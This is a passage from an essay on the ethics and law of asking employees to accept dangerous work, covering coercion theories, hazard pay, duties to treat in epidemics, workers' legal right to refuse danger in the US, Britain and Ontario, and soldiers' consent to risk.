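| It dismisses her | Yes, if dismissal would wrong her and she has no reasonable choice but to join | No, if she joins because losing the job would leave her in serious hardship |
| She loses a promotion | Usually not, even if she had earned it | Usually yes |
| She misses a bonus it never owed her | No | Yes, if she can live on her normal pay |
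| Colleagues think less of her | No | Yes |

The accounts differ most over dismissal. The microbiologist's usual work is a hundred times safer than the test, so she could reasonably expect to keep her job without running it. Dismissing her would leave her worse off than she ought to be. But suppose the organisation had hired a technician specifically to run tests like this one, told him the risks, and paid him accordingly. It may be entitled to dismiss him if he no longer wants to do the work, in which case, on Wertheimer's account, telling him so does not coerce him. If he would also lose his visa and be unable to support his family, Olsaretti would say that he does not stay voluntarily, whatever his contract promised.

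If the microbiologist had three other job offers, she could reasonably refuse and leave. Wertheimer and Olsaretti would then have no grounds to call her consent defective, even though the organisation threatened to dismiss her unfairly. Dougherty would still call it void if she gave it only because of the threat. Dougherty's answer seems better, since it would be strange if an organisation could gain permission through unfair threats from staff with good prospects but not from other staff.

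Most employees who would lose a promotion by refusing a hazardous test could still live acceptably in their current job, so on Olsaretti's view their consent to the test is usually voluntary. For Wertheimer, it matters whether the employee had earned the promotion. If running the test would give her experience that the senior post needs, the organisation does not wrong her by promoting someone who has that experience. If the test has nothing to do with the post and she is the best candidate, the organisation is punishing her for refusing. She could still reasonably refuse, so Wertheimer would probably not call this coercion, but on Dougherty's view any consent she gave to avoid the punishment would be void. Similar questions about what someone had already earned arise when staff give up equity to leave an AI company. In some research careers, a scientist who misses a promotion has to leave,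 which makes the case one of dismissal.

Both accounts allow a bonus, because if the microbiologist declines, she keeps everything the organisation owes her and has an acceptable job. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a critical review of Olsaretti's book, interprets her as saying that an offer can be so good that it amounts to force. Colburn's version of her account rightly rules this out. A $1 million bonus would be hard to turn down, but it would not make her ordinary salary any harder to live on. The answer changes if the organisation pays so little that staff need the "bonus" to cover their rent.

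Disapproval from colleagues is the mildest penalty for refusing, and they are entitled to their opinions. But in a small field, disapproval can keep someone from earning a living, because the same few colleagues write the references and review the grant applications. John Stuart Mill, writing about social pressure in *On Liberty*, said that people "might as well be imprisoned, as excluded from the means of earning their bread." If a manager asks for volunteers in front of the whole team, the organisation also becomes responsible for some of the pressure. It could avoid this by asking people privately and not announcing who refused.

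The accounts disagree because Wertheimer's test depends on what the organisation owes its staff, while Olsaretti's depends on how their lives would go if they refused. Wertheimer's moral baseline, without his requirement that the threat be hard to resist, is the better guide to whether the organisation wrongs the microbiologist by exposing her. Olsaretti's test is more useful for deciding how much the organisation should do for someone who falls ill after joining because she had nowhere else to go.

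### Hazard pay

Paying extra for dangerous work seems to avoid these problems, because nobody loses anything by declining it. Economists have a general argument for this that goes back to Adam Smith. If roofing is more dangerous than shop work but takes no more skill, builders have to pay roofers more, or too few people will apply. Economists call the difference a compensating wage differential. If a worker knows the danger and takes the riskier job when she could have had the safer one, she has apparently shown that the extra money is worth the risk to her.

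Suppose that workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for an added 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death. For every 10,000 of them, employers pay an extra $10 million a year and should expect one more death. Economists therefore put the value of a statistical life at $10 million ($1,000 ÷ 0.0001). This is the rate at which people trade money against small risks, and it does not imply that anyone would agree to die for $10 million. Governments use it to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. At the same rate, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death would be worth $10,000 to each of the ten employees. They would presumably want less for a 1 in 1,000 risk of an illness they would survive.

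The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected in the 1980s and 1990s to treating wages as evidence of how workers value their lives. People who take dangerous jobs often see themselves as meeting their responsibilities to their families, and may feel they have little choice. They may also resent the risk and want a say in how dangerous the work is, attitudes that cannot be inferred from their wages.

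In *Workplace Pollution*, Shrader-Frechette (2001) raises a similar objection to American radiation rules, which let a nuclear worker receive 5,000 millirems a year, fifty times the limit of 100 for a member of the public. She argues that hazard pay cannot justify this difference unless workers have good information and real alternatives. Appalachian coal miners might know every danger and earn good wages, but many could find no other work without leaving the region.

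She found that even the 600,000 current and former workers at American government nuclear facilities had poor information. From 1991 to 1994, a contractor at the Mound site in Ohio did not analyse test samples from workers who were carrying out decontamination. When it finally did, 15 of the 31 workers tested positive for actinium-227, a radioactive metal. Government record-keepers often entered unknown doses as zero.

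W. Kip Viscusi, a leading defender of wage-risk estimates, acknowledged that markets work badly when workers do not know the risks, and he recommended informing them. Economists can reply to Anderson that wanting to support a family is a good reason to accept a risk for money, and that banning the job would leave the family poorer. *Employer Monopsony Power Does Not Reduce the Value of a Statistical Life* (Cramer, Kniesner and Viscusi, 2025) found that American workers with few employers to choose from earn less overall, but are not paid less for each unit of added risk.

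That result counters the charge that powerful employers underpay workers for danger, but it does not show that those workers could have found safer jobs. Similarly, the reply to Anderson shows that the miner had a reason to accept the wage on offer, but not that he accepted the lack of alternatives or that his employer could not have made the mine safer.

The evidence that dangerous jobs pay more is uncertain. *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti 2023) describes persistent problems with the credibility of the estimates. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas 2025) reviews the field and concludes that the traditional method, which compares wages across jobs with different conditions, has generally failed to measure reliably what workers want. One reason is that good pay and good conditions tend to go together. This makes a premium for danger hard to isolate, but it does not refute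 Smith, since people with valuable skills may take part of their reward as safety. Mas also thinks real labour markets are not competitive enough for the theory to hold in its simple form.

*Measuring Job Risks When Hedonic Wage Models Do Not Do the Job* (2024) used data on 35,000 workers in thirty European countries and found little sign that riskier jobs paid more. People in those jobs were also less satisfied than similar workers in safer ones. If they had known the conditions in advance and been fully compensated for them, they should have been about equally satisfied.

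Older American studies suggest that the wage premium for dangerous work depends on who does it. Claims Journal (2014) reports that Matthew Hall and Emily Greenman found effectively no premium for undocumented Mexican immigrants in dangerous jobs, while legal Mexican immigrants and native-born workers did receive one. *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited* (Dorman and Hagstrom, 1998), which used data from 1982, found that non-union workers probably faced relatively high risks for relatively low wages. Some American workers seem to be paid extra for dangerous work, but those with the least power to refuse it are the least likely to receive that pay.

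The argument from wages is weaker still when an employer introduces the danger after someone has taken the job. A person who minds danger very little can choose to become a roofer, but the microbiologist chose a much safer job, so her salary is no evidence that she accepted the risk of the test. By the time the organisation proposed it, she had specialised skills and perhaps a mortgage, which made it harder to leave.

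A new payment for the test would be better evidence, provided it adds to existing pay. The organisation could give volunteers an extra $10,000, or it could cut everyone's pay by $10,000 and return the money to those who volunteer. Volunteers earn $10,000 more than refusers in both cases, so comparing their wages would not distinguish the two. But if the organisation owed everyone their original salary, only the first arrangement is an offer, because the second withholds money that refusers are owed.

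### Exploitation and undue inducement

The word "coercion" is more useful when kept for threats, though people sometimes apply it to any troubling payment for dangerous work. Two other complaints are distinct from coercion. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, for example by paying a desperate worker far less than the risk warrants. Undue inducement means offering so much that the person stops judging the risk properly.

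Exploitation, undue inducement and coercion need to be distinguished because their remedies conflict. An employer that exploits people should pay them more. An employer that offers an undue inducement may need to pay them less, or give them time and independent advice so that the money does not determine their decision. An employer that coerces people needs to remove the penalty for refusing, and changing the payment will not help.

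A large payment is not an undue inducement merely because it persuades someone to accept a risk, since that is its purpose. If the organisation offers the microbiologist $100,000, and she understands the risk and accepts because she wants to pay off her house, she is exercising normal judgement. The offer is more concerning if she stops reading the safety information or hides a medical condition that would make the illness more likely. The organisation should then worry about the quality of her decision and, if she has hidden a condition, about whether the test is safe for her.

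Exploitation raises the harder question of whether an employee's consent can be valid while the organisation still acts wrongly. Suppose a fair payment for the risk would be $10,000, but the organisation knows she is in debt and offers her $500. If she declines, she keeps her job, salary and prospects. She understands the risk and accepts because she badly needs the money.

Her consent seems valid. Refusing would have left her no worse off than she ought to be, so the organisation has not threatened her. Wertheimer's point about people in dire circumstances also applies, since treating her consent as void would take away an option she prefers to her others. But the organisation has used her debt to get a price it could not have got from someone in her position without the debt. She can complain about the price without denying that the organisation had permission to expose her. An army that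 recruits in poor towns may likewise obtain valid consent on unfair terms.

Olsaretti would be less willing to separate the two. She compares a traveller who leads a lost stranger out of the desert for free with one who will help only if the stranger agrees to work for ten years at subsistence wages. She thinks the second traveller commits an injustice by setting terms that the stranger has to accept. Bornschein doubts that the second traveller helped to force the stranger, who was already lost.

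In the desert case, the traveller could easily save the stranger's life and therefore has a duty to do it. He is threatening to withhold help he owes, so his proposal is coercive even on Wertheimer's account, and the stranger's promise should not be binding. The microbiologist's case differs because the organisation has no duty to offer her a place on the test, and she is safe if she refuses.

Someone who is free not to make a deal may still have duties about how to make it. A landlord need not let a spare room, for example, but one who does may not charge tenants of a particular race a higher rent. Similarly, an organisation that decides to run the test has to share the test's benefits fairly with the people who take the risk, even if it was free to offer them nothing and they prefer its offer to nothing. If it paid the microbiologist $500 when it should have paid $10,000, it owes her the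 other $9,500.

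## When staff must accept danger and when they may refuse

Suppose the organisation offers the microbiologist fair payment and threatens nobody, but she still declines to join the test. She has kept her claim against being exposed, so the organisation may not expose her. But she might still have done something wrong, because some role duties, which are duties people have because of their job or office, require them to face danger. A lifeguard on shift, for example, may have to swim into a riptide that a sunbather would be free to avoid.

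Much of the argument about role duties concerns health workers in epidemics. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, health workers made up about 30 per cent of reported cases, and some of their colleagues lost their jobs for refusing to come to work. In *Ethics, Pandemics, and the Duty to Treat*, Malm, May and colleagues (2008) examined five arguments that health workers must treat patients even at serious risk to themselves. They accept that everyone has a duty to help a stranger in great need when the risk is minimal, and that a special relationship can require someone to take larger risks, but only up to a limit. A lifeguard, for example, does not have to rescue a swimmer from a great white shark.

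### Agreeing to the danger

Express consent is the clearest ground for a duty to accept danger. Malm and colleagues imagine an infectious-disease doctor whose contract requires her to treat contagious patients who come to the emergency room. The hospital pays her extra for long hours or quarantine and provides someone to arrange care for her children. Nobody would seriously deny that she has a duty to treat these patients. But few health workers have contracts like this, and a pandemic may call for work that is in nobody's job description, such as a school nurse vaccinating the whole town.

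Express consent suits research better than hospital care, where epidemics can arise unexpectedly. An employer that plans to study a dangerous pathogen can describe the work and its risks in advance, in the job advertisement. A technician who takes the job on those terms has promised to do the work, which gives him a duty that the microbiologist lacks. He can still withdraw his permission to be exposed, but doing so would break that promise.

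Few people think firefighters need a special contract clause before they have a duty to fight fires. *Can "presumed consent" justify the duty to treat infectious diseases?* examines the philosopher Norman Daniels's argument that people who choose a profession accept its inherent risks. Malm and colleagues raise several objections to this idea of implied consent. A danger can be common in an activity without anyone agreeing to it. For example, women who walk home alone at night have not consented to the risk of attack. Treating the sick is a proper part of health care, but medicine is now so specialized that a dermatologist can reasonably say she never agreed to treat deadly infections.

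Silence also counts as agreement only if people know they are being asked and can refuse without sacrificing too much. In one survey of American doctors, only slightly more than half of those who replied thought they had a duty to treat patients in an outbreak of an unknown and potentially deadly illness. If people can refuse only by staying out of health care altogether, the sacrifice is too great. And a receptionist or laboratory technician may not understand the risks well enough to accept them just by taking the job.

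Some writers on Covid-19 kept the idea of implied consent but limited it to particular roles. *Balancing the duty to treat with the duty to family* argues that people can implicitly consent only to risks inherent in their role. An infectious-disease specialist therefore accepts a higher risk of infection, but not a risk of assault. In research, a prion technician has likewise agreed to work with prions, but not to wear latex gloves when cut-resistant ones would be safer. The microbiologist's job does not commit her to the test, which is far more dangerous than her usual work.

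### Training, benefits and oaths

Skill also seems to affect who must accept danger, since a virologist is more useful in an outbreak than a poet and knows better how to avoid infection. Malm and colleagues reply that this argument supports either too broad a duty or too weak a one. If ability creates the duty, it falls equally on retired doctors and on doctors who lost their licences for fraud, and an unusually compassionate person would do wrong by becoming an artist instead of a hospice worker. If the duty exists because training makes helping safer, experts have only the same duty as everyone else, to help when the risk is minimal. A tall man may have to wade into a three-foot river to save a child when a much shorter woman need not, but he does not have to accept more danger than she does.

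The training can also be poor. In *Heroism is Not a Plan*, published in Bioethics Today, a health worker described preparing for Covid-19 with five half-hour online videos and some suggestions on reusing a mask for days.

A country's only specialist in a new pathogen has a strong reason to help if she can work behind good protection. The authorities have reason to ask her because her skill is rare, but its rarity does not determine how much danger she must accept.

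The argument from reciprocity is that health workers owe society something in return for their benefits. The public pays for much of their training, and licensing gives doctors prestige, higher incomes and protection from competition. Because licensing also keeps other people from learning to practise medicine, society has nobody else to turn to in a pandemic. Malm and colleagues consider reciprocity the best ground after express consent, at least for doctors. The argument's weakness is that those who benefit most do not always face the most danger. Nurses may have the greatest exposure because they spend the longest with patients, yet as a group they have gained far less than doctors. *Stopping exploitation*, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, argues for paying health workers properly for the risks they take.

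The mismatch between rewards and risks can be worse in a laboratory. The head of a research group gets the grants and most of the credit, while a technician on a short contract slices the infected tissue. If reciprocity obliges anyone in the group to take the dangerous shifts, it obliges the head, since a 24-year-old technician has received very little to reciprocate. Scientists also lack the legal monopoly that doctors have, though a government may depend on the few laboratories equipped to handle the deadliest pathogens.

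The last ground is the oaths and codes of the professions. In 1847, the American Medical Association told doctors to keep working through epidemics "even at the jeopardy of their own lives". It dropped that wording in 1957 and removed the rest of the duty from its guidance twenty years later, when many people thought that medicine had defeated infectious disease. An oath it adopted in 2001 again commits doctors to use their skills at some risk to themselves. Malm and colleagues object that only about a quarter of American doctors belonged to the association, and that two residents of an apartment building cannot bind their neighbours by writing a code of conduct. A review of 61 professional codes found that 29 did not mention a duty to treat and another 23 had only broad statements.

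Covid-19 led the American Medical Association to revisit how much danger doctors must accept. According to its *Pandemic Ethics and the Duty of Care*, delegates voted in June 2021 to ask the association's ethics council to reconsider the limits of each doctor's duty, given the dangers to doctors, their families and their colleagues. Most laboratory scientists take no oath, and their codes of conduct mainly cover honesty and the safety of other people.

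Of the five grounds, only a clear agreement can support a duty for research staff to accept more than a small risk. Malm and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about health care, where they recommend asking many more workers for express consent in advance. They cite the hurricane plan of Galveston, Texas, under which some city workers commit to report for duty in a storm. The city pays them for this, and they must arrange care for their children and pets beforehand.

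### Duty, blame and punishment

Suppose one of the ten employees promises to work on the test for the full year, then stops coming in. The promise gave him a duty, but he may not deserve blame for failing to fulfill it. Malm and colleagues define a duty as something a person ought to do and can be blamed for not doing, unless they have a justification or an excuse. If the employee's daughter has just started chemotherapy and he might bring an infection home, he has a justification, because protecting her matters more than keeping his promise. If he panicked after seeing a colleague collapse, he may have only an excuse, meaning that he ought to have come in but few people would blame him.

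Even if an employee who refuses deserves blame, his employer may not be entitled to punish him. Malm and colleagues give the example of a gunman who demands a wallet. The victim would be wise to hand it over, but the threat does not morally oblige her to. Similarly, a hospital's power to dismiss nurses who stay at home does not show that they had a duty to come in. Conversely, if a virologist owes it to the public to help in an outbreak, her company has no right to enforce that duty.

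People who talk about a "duty to treat" often skip these steps. *Pandem-ethics* recounts a warning from the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol that the phrase might be used to intimidate staff, because it makes pressure on them look morally justified. *‘Your country needs you’* discusses how hospitals should have assigned staff to high-risk work during Covid-19. It rejects a strong duty to treat, which would let hospitals send doctors wherever they would help patients most, and argues that professional duties do not necessarily require staff to treat patients at high personal risk.

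An employer may respond, within limits, when an employee breaks a promise to it. The organisation can take him off the project and stop his extra pay. Dismissing him is harder to justify if his ordinary job still exists and he does it well. If the organisation broke its own side of the bargain, for example by leaving a worn seal in place, it cannot fairly hold him to his promise. Civilian employers cannot imprison someone for disobeying an order to go into danger, as an army can, and many countries protect some refusals even from ordinary discipline.

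### The American test

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). On 28 June 1974, a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool factory in Marion, Ohio, fell to his death through a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. The screen caught parts that dropped from overhead conveyors, and maintenance workers sometimes had to step on it to remove them. Several had fallen partly through it before.

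Two of his colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, inspected the screen with their foreman and pointed out the dangerous areas. The two men then asked the plant's safety director how to reach the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. He gave them the number but told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing. Deemer called the agency that day. The next night, the foreman ordered them to work on a section of the old screen, although the company had by then forbidden anyone to step on it. They refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

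The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the federal regulation that protects refusals like theirs. Its central passage, which FindLaw's *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* reproduces, still has the same wording. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo to OSHA's investigators from the head of its whistleblower programme, lists five conditions:

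1. The worker reasonably fears death or serious injury.
2. She refuses in good faith.
3. She has no reasonable alternative.
4. There is too little time to remove the danger through the normal legal channels.
5. Where possible, she has asked the employer to correct the danger and has not succeeded.

A refusal has to meet all of them, as OSHA (1983) told a man who had complained about the drug company Parke-Davis.

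The first condition requires that a reasonable person in the worker's position would share her fear. The Supreme Court wrote of an "imminent" risk, but Garrahan told investigators that the risk need not be imminent. The regulation requires a "real danger" but sets no numerical threshold. A 1 in 1,000 chance of serious, lasting illness is far higher than most workers face, but an employer could argue that it is not a "real danger" because 999 people in 1,000 would escape harm.

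The good-faith requirement excludes people who use safety as a pretext, for example to avoid a dull shift. A reasonable alternative could be another task or an easy way to do the same task more safely. If the manager offers the microbiologist her usual bench work for the day, she has to take it.

The fourth condition is the biggest obstacle for research staff. In one of Garrahan's examples, an employer told a labourer to drive a forklift he said he had never been trained to use, and dismissed him about ten minutes after he refused. OSHA rejected his complaint because he had not called the agency first. Garrahan objected that nobody had checked whether he had time to call. The invented test lasts a year and the organisation announces it in advance, so the microbiologist has plenty of time to call OSHA, and a simple refusal would probably not meet the condition. If she calls, the inspector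 may find that the organisation has broken no rule. According to OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, a worker can also meet this condition if an inspection has already happened, though she would still have to satisfy the other four.

Deemer and Cornwell easily met the fifth condition, since they had complained to everyone from the foreman to the safety director. Even a valid refusal does not guarantee pay. The regulation forbids the employer to treat the worker worse than others in a similar position, and the Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether withholding the six hours' pay broke this rule. If a court later finds that a worker refused unreasonably or in bad faith, the employer may discipline or dismiss her.

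Under the National Labor Relations Act, most private-sector employees also have the right to stop work together over safety, without meeting OSHA's five conditions. If several of the ten employees refused as a group, they would be in a stronger legal position than the microbiologist on her own. But the Act does not protect supervisors, and many senior scientists are supervisors.

### Refusing in other countries

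The International Labour Organization adopted a broader standard, Convention 155, in 1981. It protects workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a situation they have reasonable justification to believe is an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Employers may not make them go back while the danger continues. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and the United States has not. But in 2022 the organization added a safe and healthy working environment to the fundamental principles that all its members must respect.

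In Britain, section 44 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects people who leave their workplace, or refuse to return to it, because they reasonably believe they face a serious and imminent danger that they could not be expected to avert. They do not have to show that they had no time to call an inspector. The section originally covered only employees. A union that represents couriers and other gig workers successfully challenged this limit in the High Court in 2020, and the government extended the protection to the wider legal category of "workers" from 31 May 2021. The separate rule that makes it automatically unfair to dismiss someone for such a refusal still covers only employees.

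British tribunals look closely at whether an employee's belief that they were in danger was reasonable. In *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting* (2022), a man stayed away from work early in the Covid-19 pandemic because he feared infecting his vulnerable children. He lost in the Court of Appeal. The tribunal had found that he did not reasonably believe his workplace was seriously and imminently dangerous, since it was large and staff could usually keep their distance.

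Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act gives workers a broader right to refuse than the American rule does. Under section 43, a worker may refuse work if she has reason to believe that equipment, the physical condition of the workplace or workplace violence is likely to endanger her, even if the danger is not imminent. She reports her refusal to the employer, who must investigate with a worker representative present. If she still has reasonable grounds for concern, she can keep refusing, and a government inspector comes to decide the matter. The American rule, by contrast, expects a worker who has time to call an inspector to do so instead of refusing.

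The employer may meanwhile give the task to someone else, but only after telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it. This disclosure also protects the other nine employees, who could hardly give informed consent if the organisation hid the microbiologist's objections from them.

### Is danger inherent in research?

In Ontario, people in certain jobs may not refuse dangerous work if the danger is inherent in the work or a normal condition of it, or if refusing would directly endanger someone else. These limits apply to police officers, firefighters and prison staff, and to people who work in hospitals, care homes and ambulance services. They also apply to staff at laboratories that the government runs or that are licensed to test medical specimens. A technician at a provincial public health laboratory is therefore subject to the limits, but one who handles the same virus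 for a university or a drug company usually is not.

Firefighters have a limited right to refuse dangerous work mainly because somebody may die while an inspector investigates. This reason applies less to laboratories, which choose their own experiments, materials and dates. If a technician refuses on Monday, the laboratory can usually run the experiment a month later. There is still a case for limiting the right to refuse in hazardous research, because a prion laboratory cannot function if its staff may refuse to work with prions, and people know this when they join. The limit makes more sense when a laboratory is testing patients' samples during an outbreak, or when someone who stopped work would leave an open container of virus behind.

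Even in jobs on the list, "inherent" should cover only the danger that remains after the employer has taken proper care. Otherwise, an employer could remove the right to refuse by running a dangerous laboratory until the danger became normal. On this reading, the microbiologist could refuse the test even if her laboratory were on the list, because a risk a hundred times greater than usual is not a normal condition of her job.

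The United States has considered a related exception to employers' general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. In July 2025, OSHA proposed that this duty should not cover "inherently risky" activities that are intrinsic to professional, athletic or entertainment occupations. According to Jenner & Block's *OSHA’s Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape*, the proposal builds on a dissent that Brett Kavanaugh wrote as an appeals court judge in a case about a trainer killed by an orca at SeaWorld. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA’s “Interpretation of the General Duty Clause” proposed rule* strongly opposed any narrowing of the duty.

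If "professional" came to include scientists, a laboratory might argue that the general duty did not cover the dangers its staff were studying. Narrowing the duty would also weaken the argument for the right to refuse dangerous work. That right is a separate rule, but the Supreme Court defended it in *Whirlpool* partly as a way to make the general duty effective.

### How well the protection works

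An American worker whose employer punishes her for a valid refusal has 30 days to complain to OSHA. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* explains that if the investigator finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, government lawyers decide whether to sue on her behalf. Federal courts have held that she cannot sue under this law herself.

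Complaints seldom end in a finding for the worker. In the fiscal year 2023, OSHA reached 2,688 decisions on retaliation complaints under the main workplace safety law:

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit | 12 | 0.4% |
| Settled | 675 | 25% |
| Withdrawn | 451 | 17% |
| Dismissed | 1,550 | 58% |

These figures include people punished for reporting a danger as well as people who refused to face one. The tiny number of findings for workers makes the system look worse than it is, because employers have good reason to settle the strongest cases. Still, about three-quarters of the complaints ended with neither a settlement nor a finding for the worker.

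Some of the dismissed complaints may have been weak, but investigators also made mistakes. Garrahan reported that investigators may have misapplied the refusal rule in about 22 per cent of the cases discussed at OSHA's internal reviews in 2014. One worker said the fumes from a new chemical had made him pass out several times. His employer moved him to the night shift so that nobody else would be exposed, refused to ventilate the room, and eventually fired him. OSHA rejected his complaint as an "invalid work refusal". But he had also complained to management and asked the manufacturer for safety information, and OSHA should have investigated both.

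The process is also slow. In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints under the 25 retaliation laws it enforces and opened cases on 3,352. Its pending investigations were 151 days old on average, down from 187 a year earlier but still a long wait for a researcher on a one-year contract.

The molecular biologist Becky McClain did better under state law. She raised concerns about safety at the Pfizer laboratory in Groton, Connecticut, where she worked. According to The Day's *Jury awards ex-Pfizer scientist $1.37 million*, she claimed that repeated exposure to genetically engineered viruses had given her a condition that caused periodic paralysis, joint pain and fatigue. After Pfizer dismissed her, she sued. The U.S. District Court's *McClain v. Pfizer Inc* records that a judge threw out six of her claims before trial, but in 2010 a jury found for her on the other two, retaliation for whistleblowing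 and for exercising free speech. The court also awarded her punitive damages and legal fees. An appeals court upheld the verdict in December 2012.

The jury's verdict was about how Pfizer treated her for speaking up. The Day's *Appeals court backs scientist in Pfizer retaliation case* reports that her claim that the laboratory had made her ill was never heard, so the jury did not decide it. She also said that Pfizer cited intellectual property when it refused to release records that might have identified the virus. Her success depended partly on where she worked. Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *Court of Appeals affirms $1.37 million verdict for Connecticut whistleblower* (2013) noted that New York's law was much less favourable to employees, though New York has since strengthened it.

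### Harms and people the laws miss

Laws on refusal work best against a sudden danger that anyone can see, such as a weak screen 20 feet above a factory floor. Many research hazards cause harm more slowly. The Online Ethics Center's *Hazardous Materials* (1999), a teaching case, describes Anna, a graduate research assistant who learns at a safety seminar that drilling a lead and arsenic compound, or heating it above 400°F, releases inhalable particles. A fellow student is doing both, and the rest of the group cook and eat in the same room. Her professor, who is soon up for tenure, says that modifying the laboratory would mean firing several students. He suggests that she not discuss the problem with the others.

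The American refusal rule would probably not protect Anna if she stopped work, because she is unlikely to be seriously injured that afternoon and has time to call an inspector. In 1970, Congress considered a clause for dangers like this one. Once the government had found a substance potentially toxic and 60 days had passed, workers could have stayed away from harmful concentrations on full pay unless the employer gave them proper information and protective equipment. Congress dropped the clause, mainly because of the pay. Whirlpool later argued that this showed Congress did not want workers to walk off the job. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the clause had dealt with slower dangers than those in the regulation. The ruling preserved the right to refuse but left workers like Anna without the protection Congress had dropped.

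Psychological injury is just as hard to fit into these laws. A research assistant who transcribes interviews with torture survivors may become ill after months of work, but no single recording is likely to count as a danger of serious injury. All the examples in Garrahan's memo involve physical hazards. Ontario's law covers equipment, physical conditions and violence, which do not obviously include distressing material. Convention 155 refers to "health", which could include mental health, but the danger must still be imminent.

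Contractors' rights depend on where they work. Ontario's law covers almost anyone who is paid for work or services. Britain's covers many agency and casual workers, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. The American safety law protects temporary agency staff but generally not independent contractors. It also excludes state and local government employees, including those at public universities, unless their state or territory runs its own approved programme, as 29 do. Some newer laws protect people who report dangers at AI companies, but this protection does not include a right to refuse dangerous work.

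Retaliation is especially hard to prove when it takes the form of a lost promotion. The reason for dismissing the microbiologist the day after she refuses would be fairly obvious, but if the organisation promotes a colleague eight months later, it can say that the colleague had more relevant experience. That may be true because the colleague ran the test. In the United States, the microbiologist would have to show that she would have got the post if she had not refused. In Britain the employer has to show why it acted as it did, and in Ontario it has to prove that it did not retaliate. These rules help, but most employers can find a plausible reason for choosing one good candidate over another. The organisation could do more by keeping refusers' names from the people who decide promotions, and by giving refusers another way to gain the experience the senior post requires.

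## What soldiers agree to when they enlist

Soldiers accept deadly risks as part of their job, and in a volunteer army they do so under a contract. If taking a dangerous job can settle what an employer may do to its staff, enlistment should be the clearest example, but philosophers disagree about how much enlistment settles.

When a volunteer enlists, she might permit enemy soldiers to attack her, or she might permit her own state to send her into danger. She could give either permission without the other, though both could lead to the same death. The permission she gives her state is much closer to what an employee gives an employer.

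### Permission to the enemy

Just war theory is the branch of ethics about when a state may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. In its traditional version, soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, even if one side is an unjust aggressor, and they do wrong only if they break the rules of fighting, for example by targeting civilians. The best-known modern defender of this version is the American philosopher Michael Walzer.

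In *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006), Jeff McMahan objects to the usual explanation that soldiers lose their right not to be attacked by posing a threat to others. He argues that outside war, people do not lose this right merely by posing a threat. If a stranger attacks you with a knife and you fight back, you are a threat to him, but he does not gain a right to stab you in self-defence. Soldiers who defend their country against an invasion have likewise done nothing to make themselves liable to harm. If the invaders do not wrong these soldiers by killing them, the soldiers must have waived their right not to be attacked.

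Walzer suggested in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers sometimes consent to being attacked. He thought war is no crime when they fight freely, "choosing one another as enemies and designing their own battles". McMahan compares this to a boxing match. Boxers who enter the ring permit each other to throw punches, so neither wrongs the other by doing so.

McMahan objects that most soldiers have not consented to be killed, least of all those who took up arms to defend their country against invasion. He adds that consent would not be enough, since it is generally wrong to kill a man in a duel even if he agreed to fight. Finally, he argues that an unjust war has victims besides the soldiers, because an army that kills willing opponents to conquer a city still wrongs the people who live there.

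Hurka (2007), in *Liability and just cause*, thought that consent was a better explanation when both armies were made up of volunteers. By joining, soldiers on each side have "freely accepted that they may permissibly be killed". The Open University's *The voluntariness argument* explains his view by comparing enlisting to accepting a job. You normally have a right to stay in bed, but you lose it when you accept a job, because your employer may insist that you turn up. On this view, soldiers temporarily give up their right not to be killed.

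But a recruit's contract is with her own state, and like any employment contract, it gives no rights to the employer's rivals. McMahan replied in *Killing in War* (2009) that accepting a risk of attack is different from waiving the right not to be attacked. Someone who walks home through a dangerous neighbourhood may know about the muggers and think the shortcut worth the risk, but a mugger who attacks them still wrongs them. Similarly, the recruit knows that enemy soldiers may shoot at her but has not given them permission to. The microbiologist's consent is different because she gives it to the organisation that will expose her.

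Conscripts are also a difficulty for Hurka's view, since they did not choose to join. In the Falklands War of 1982, most of the Argentine soldiers on the islands were conscripts, while the British forces were volunteers. If soldiers could permissibly be killed only because they had enlisted, the Argentines would have been permitted to kill the British, but the British would not have been permitted to kill the Argentine conscripts, although Argentina had started the war by invading. Walzer separately argued that when soldiers fight under compulsion, the war is not *their* crime. McMahan accepts that a threat may excuse a soldier who kills for an unjust cause, but he denies that it gives the soldier a right to kill.

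Of all volunteer soldiers, those who enlist to resist an invasion are the hardest to believe consented to being killed. McMahan (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers*, imagines Poles who joined the army to defend their country from the Nazis, perhaps days before German soldiers killed them. They joined to stop the invaders, so it would be absurd to read their enlistment as permission for the invaders to kill them.

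### Benbaji's contract between armies

Benbaji (2011), in *The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience*, offers a more careful version of the argument from consent. He agrees that joining an army does not waive a soldier's rights against the enemy by itself. It does so only under three conditions:

1. Rules that allow soldiers on both sides to fight are better for everyone concerned than rules that allow only the just side to fight.
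2. The rules are fair, so they do not result from unfair inequalities between states or people, or create or maintain them.
3. Soldiers accept these rules when they take on the role.

Benbaji argues that because states cannot trust each other to disarm, each needs an army to deter aggressors and soldiers who will obey. But a decent person could not promise to obey if that might mean violating the rights of innocent people on the other side. If all soldiers have waived their rights against one another, each can make the promise, knowing that even in an unjust war they will not violate their opponents' rights.

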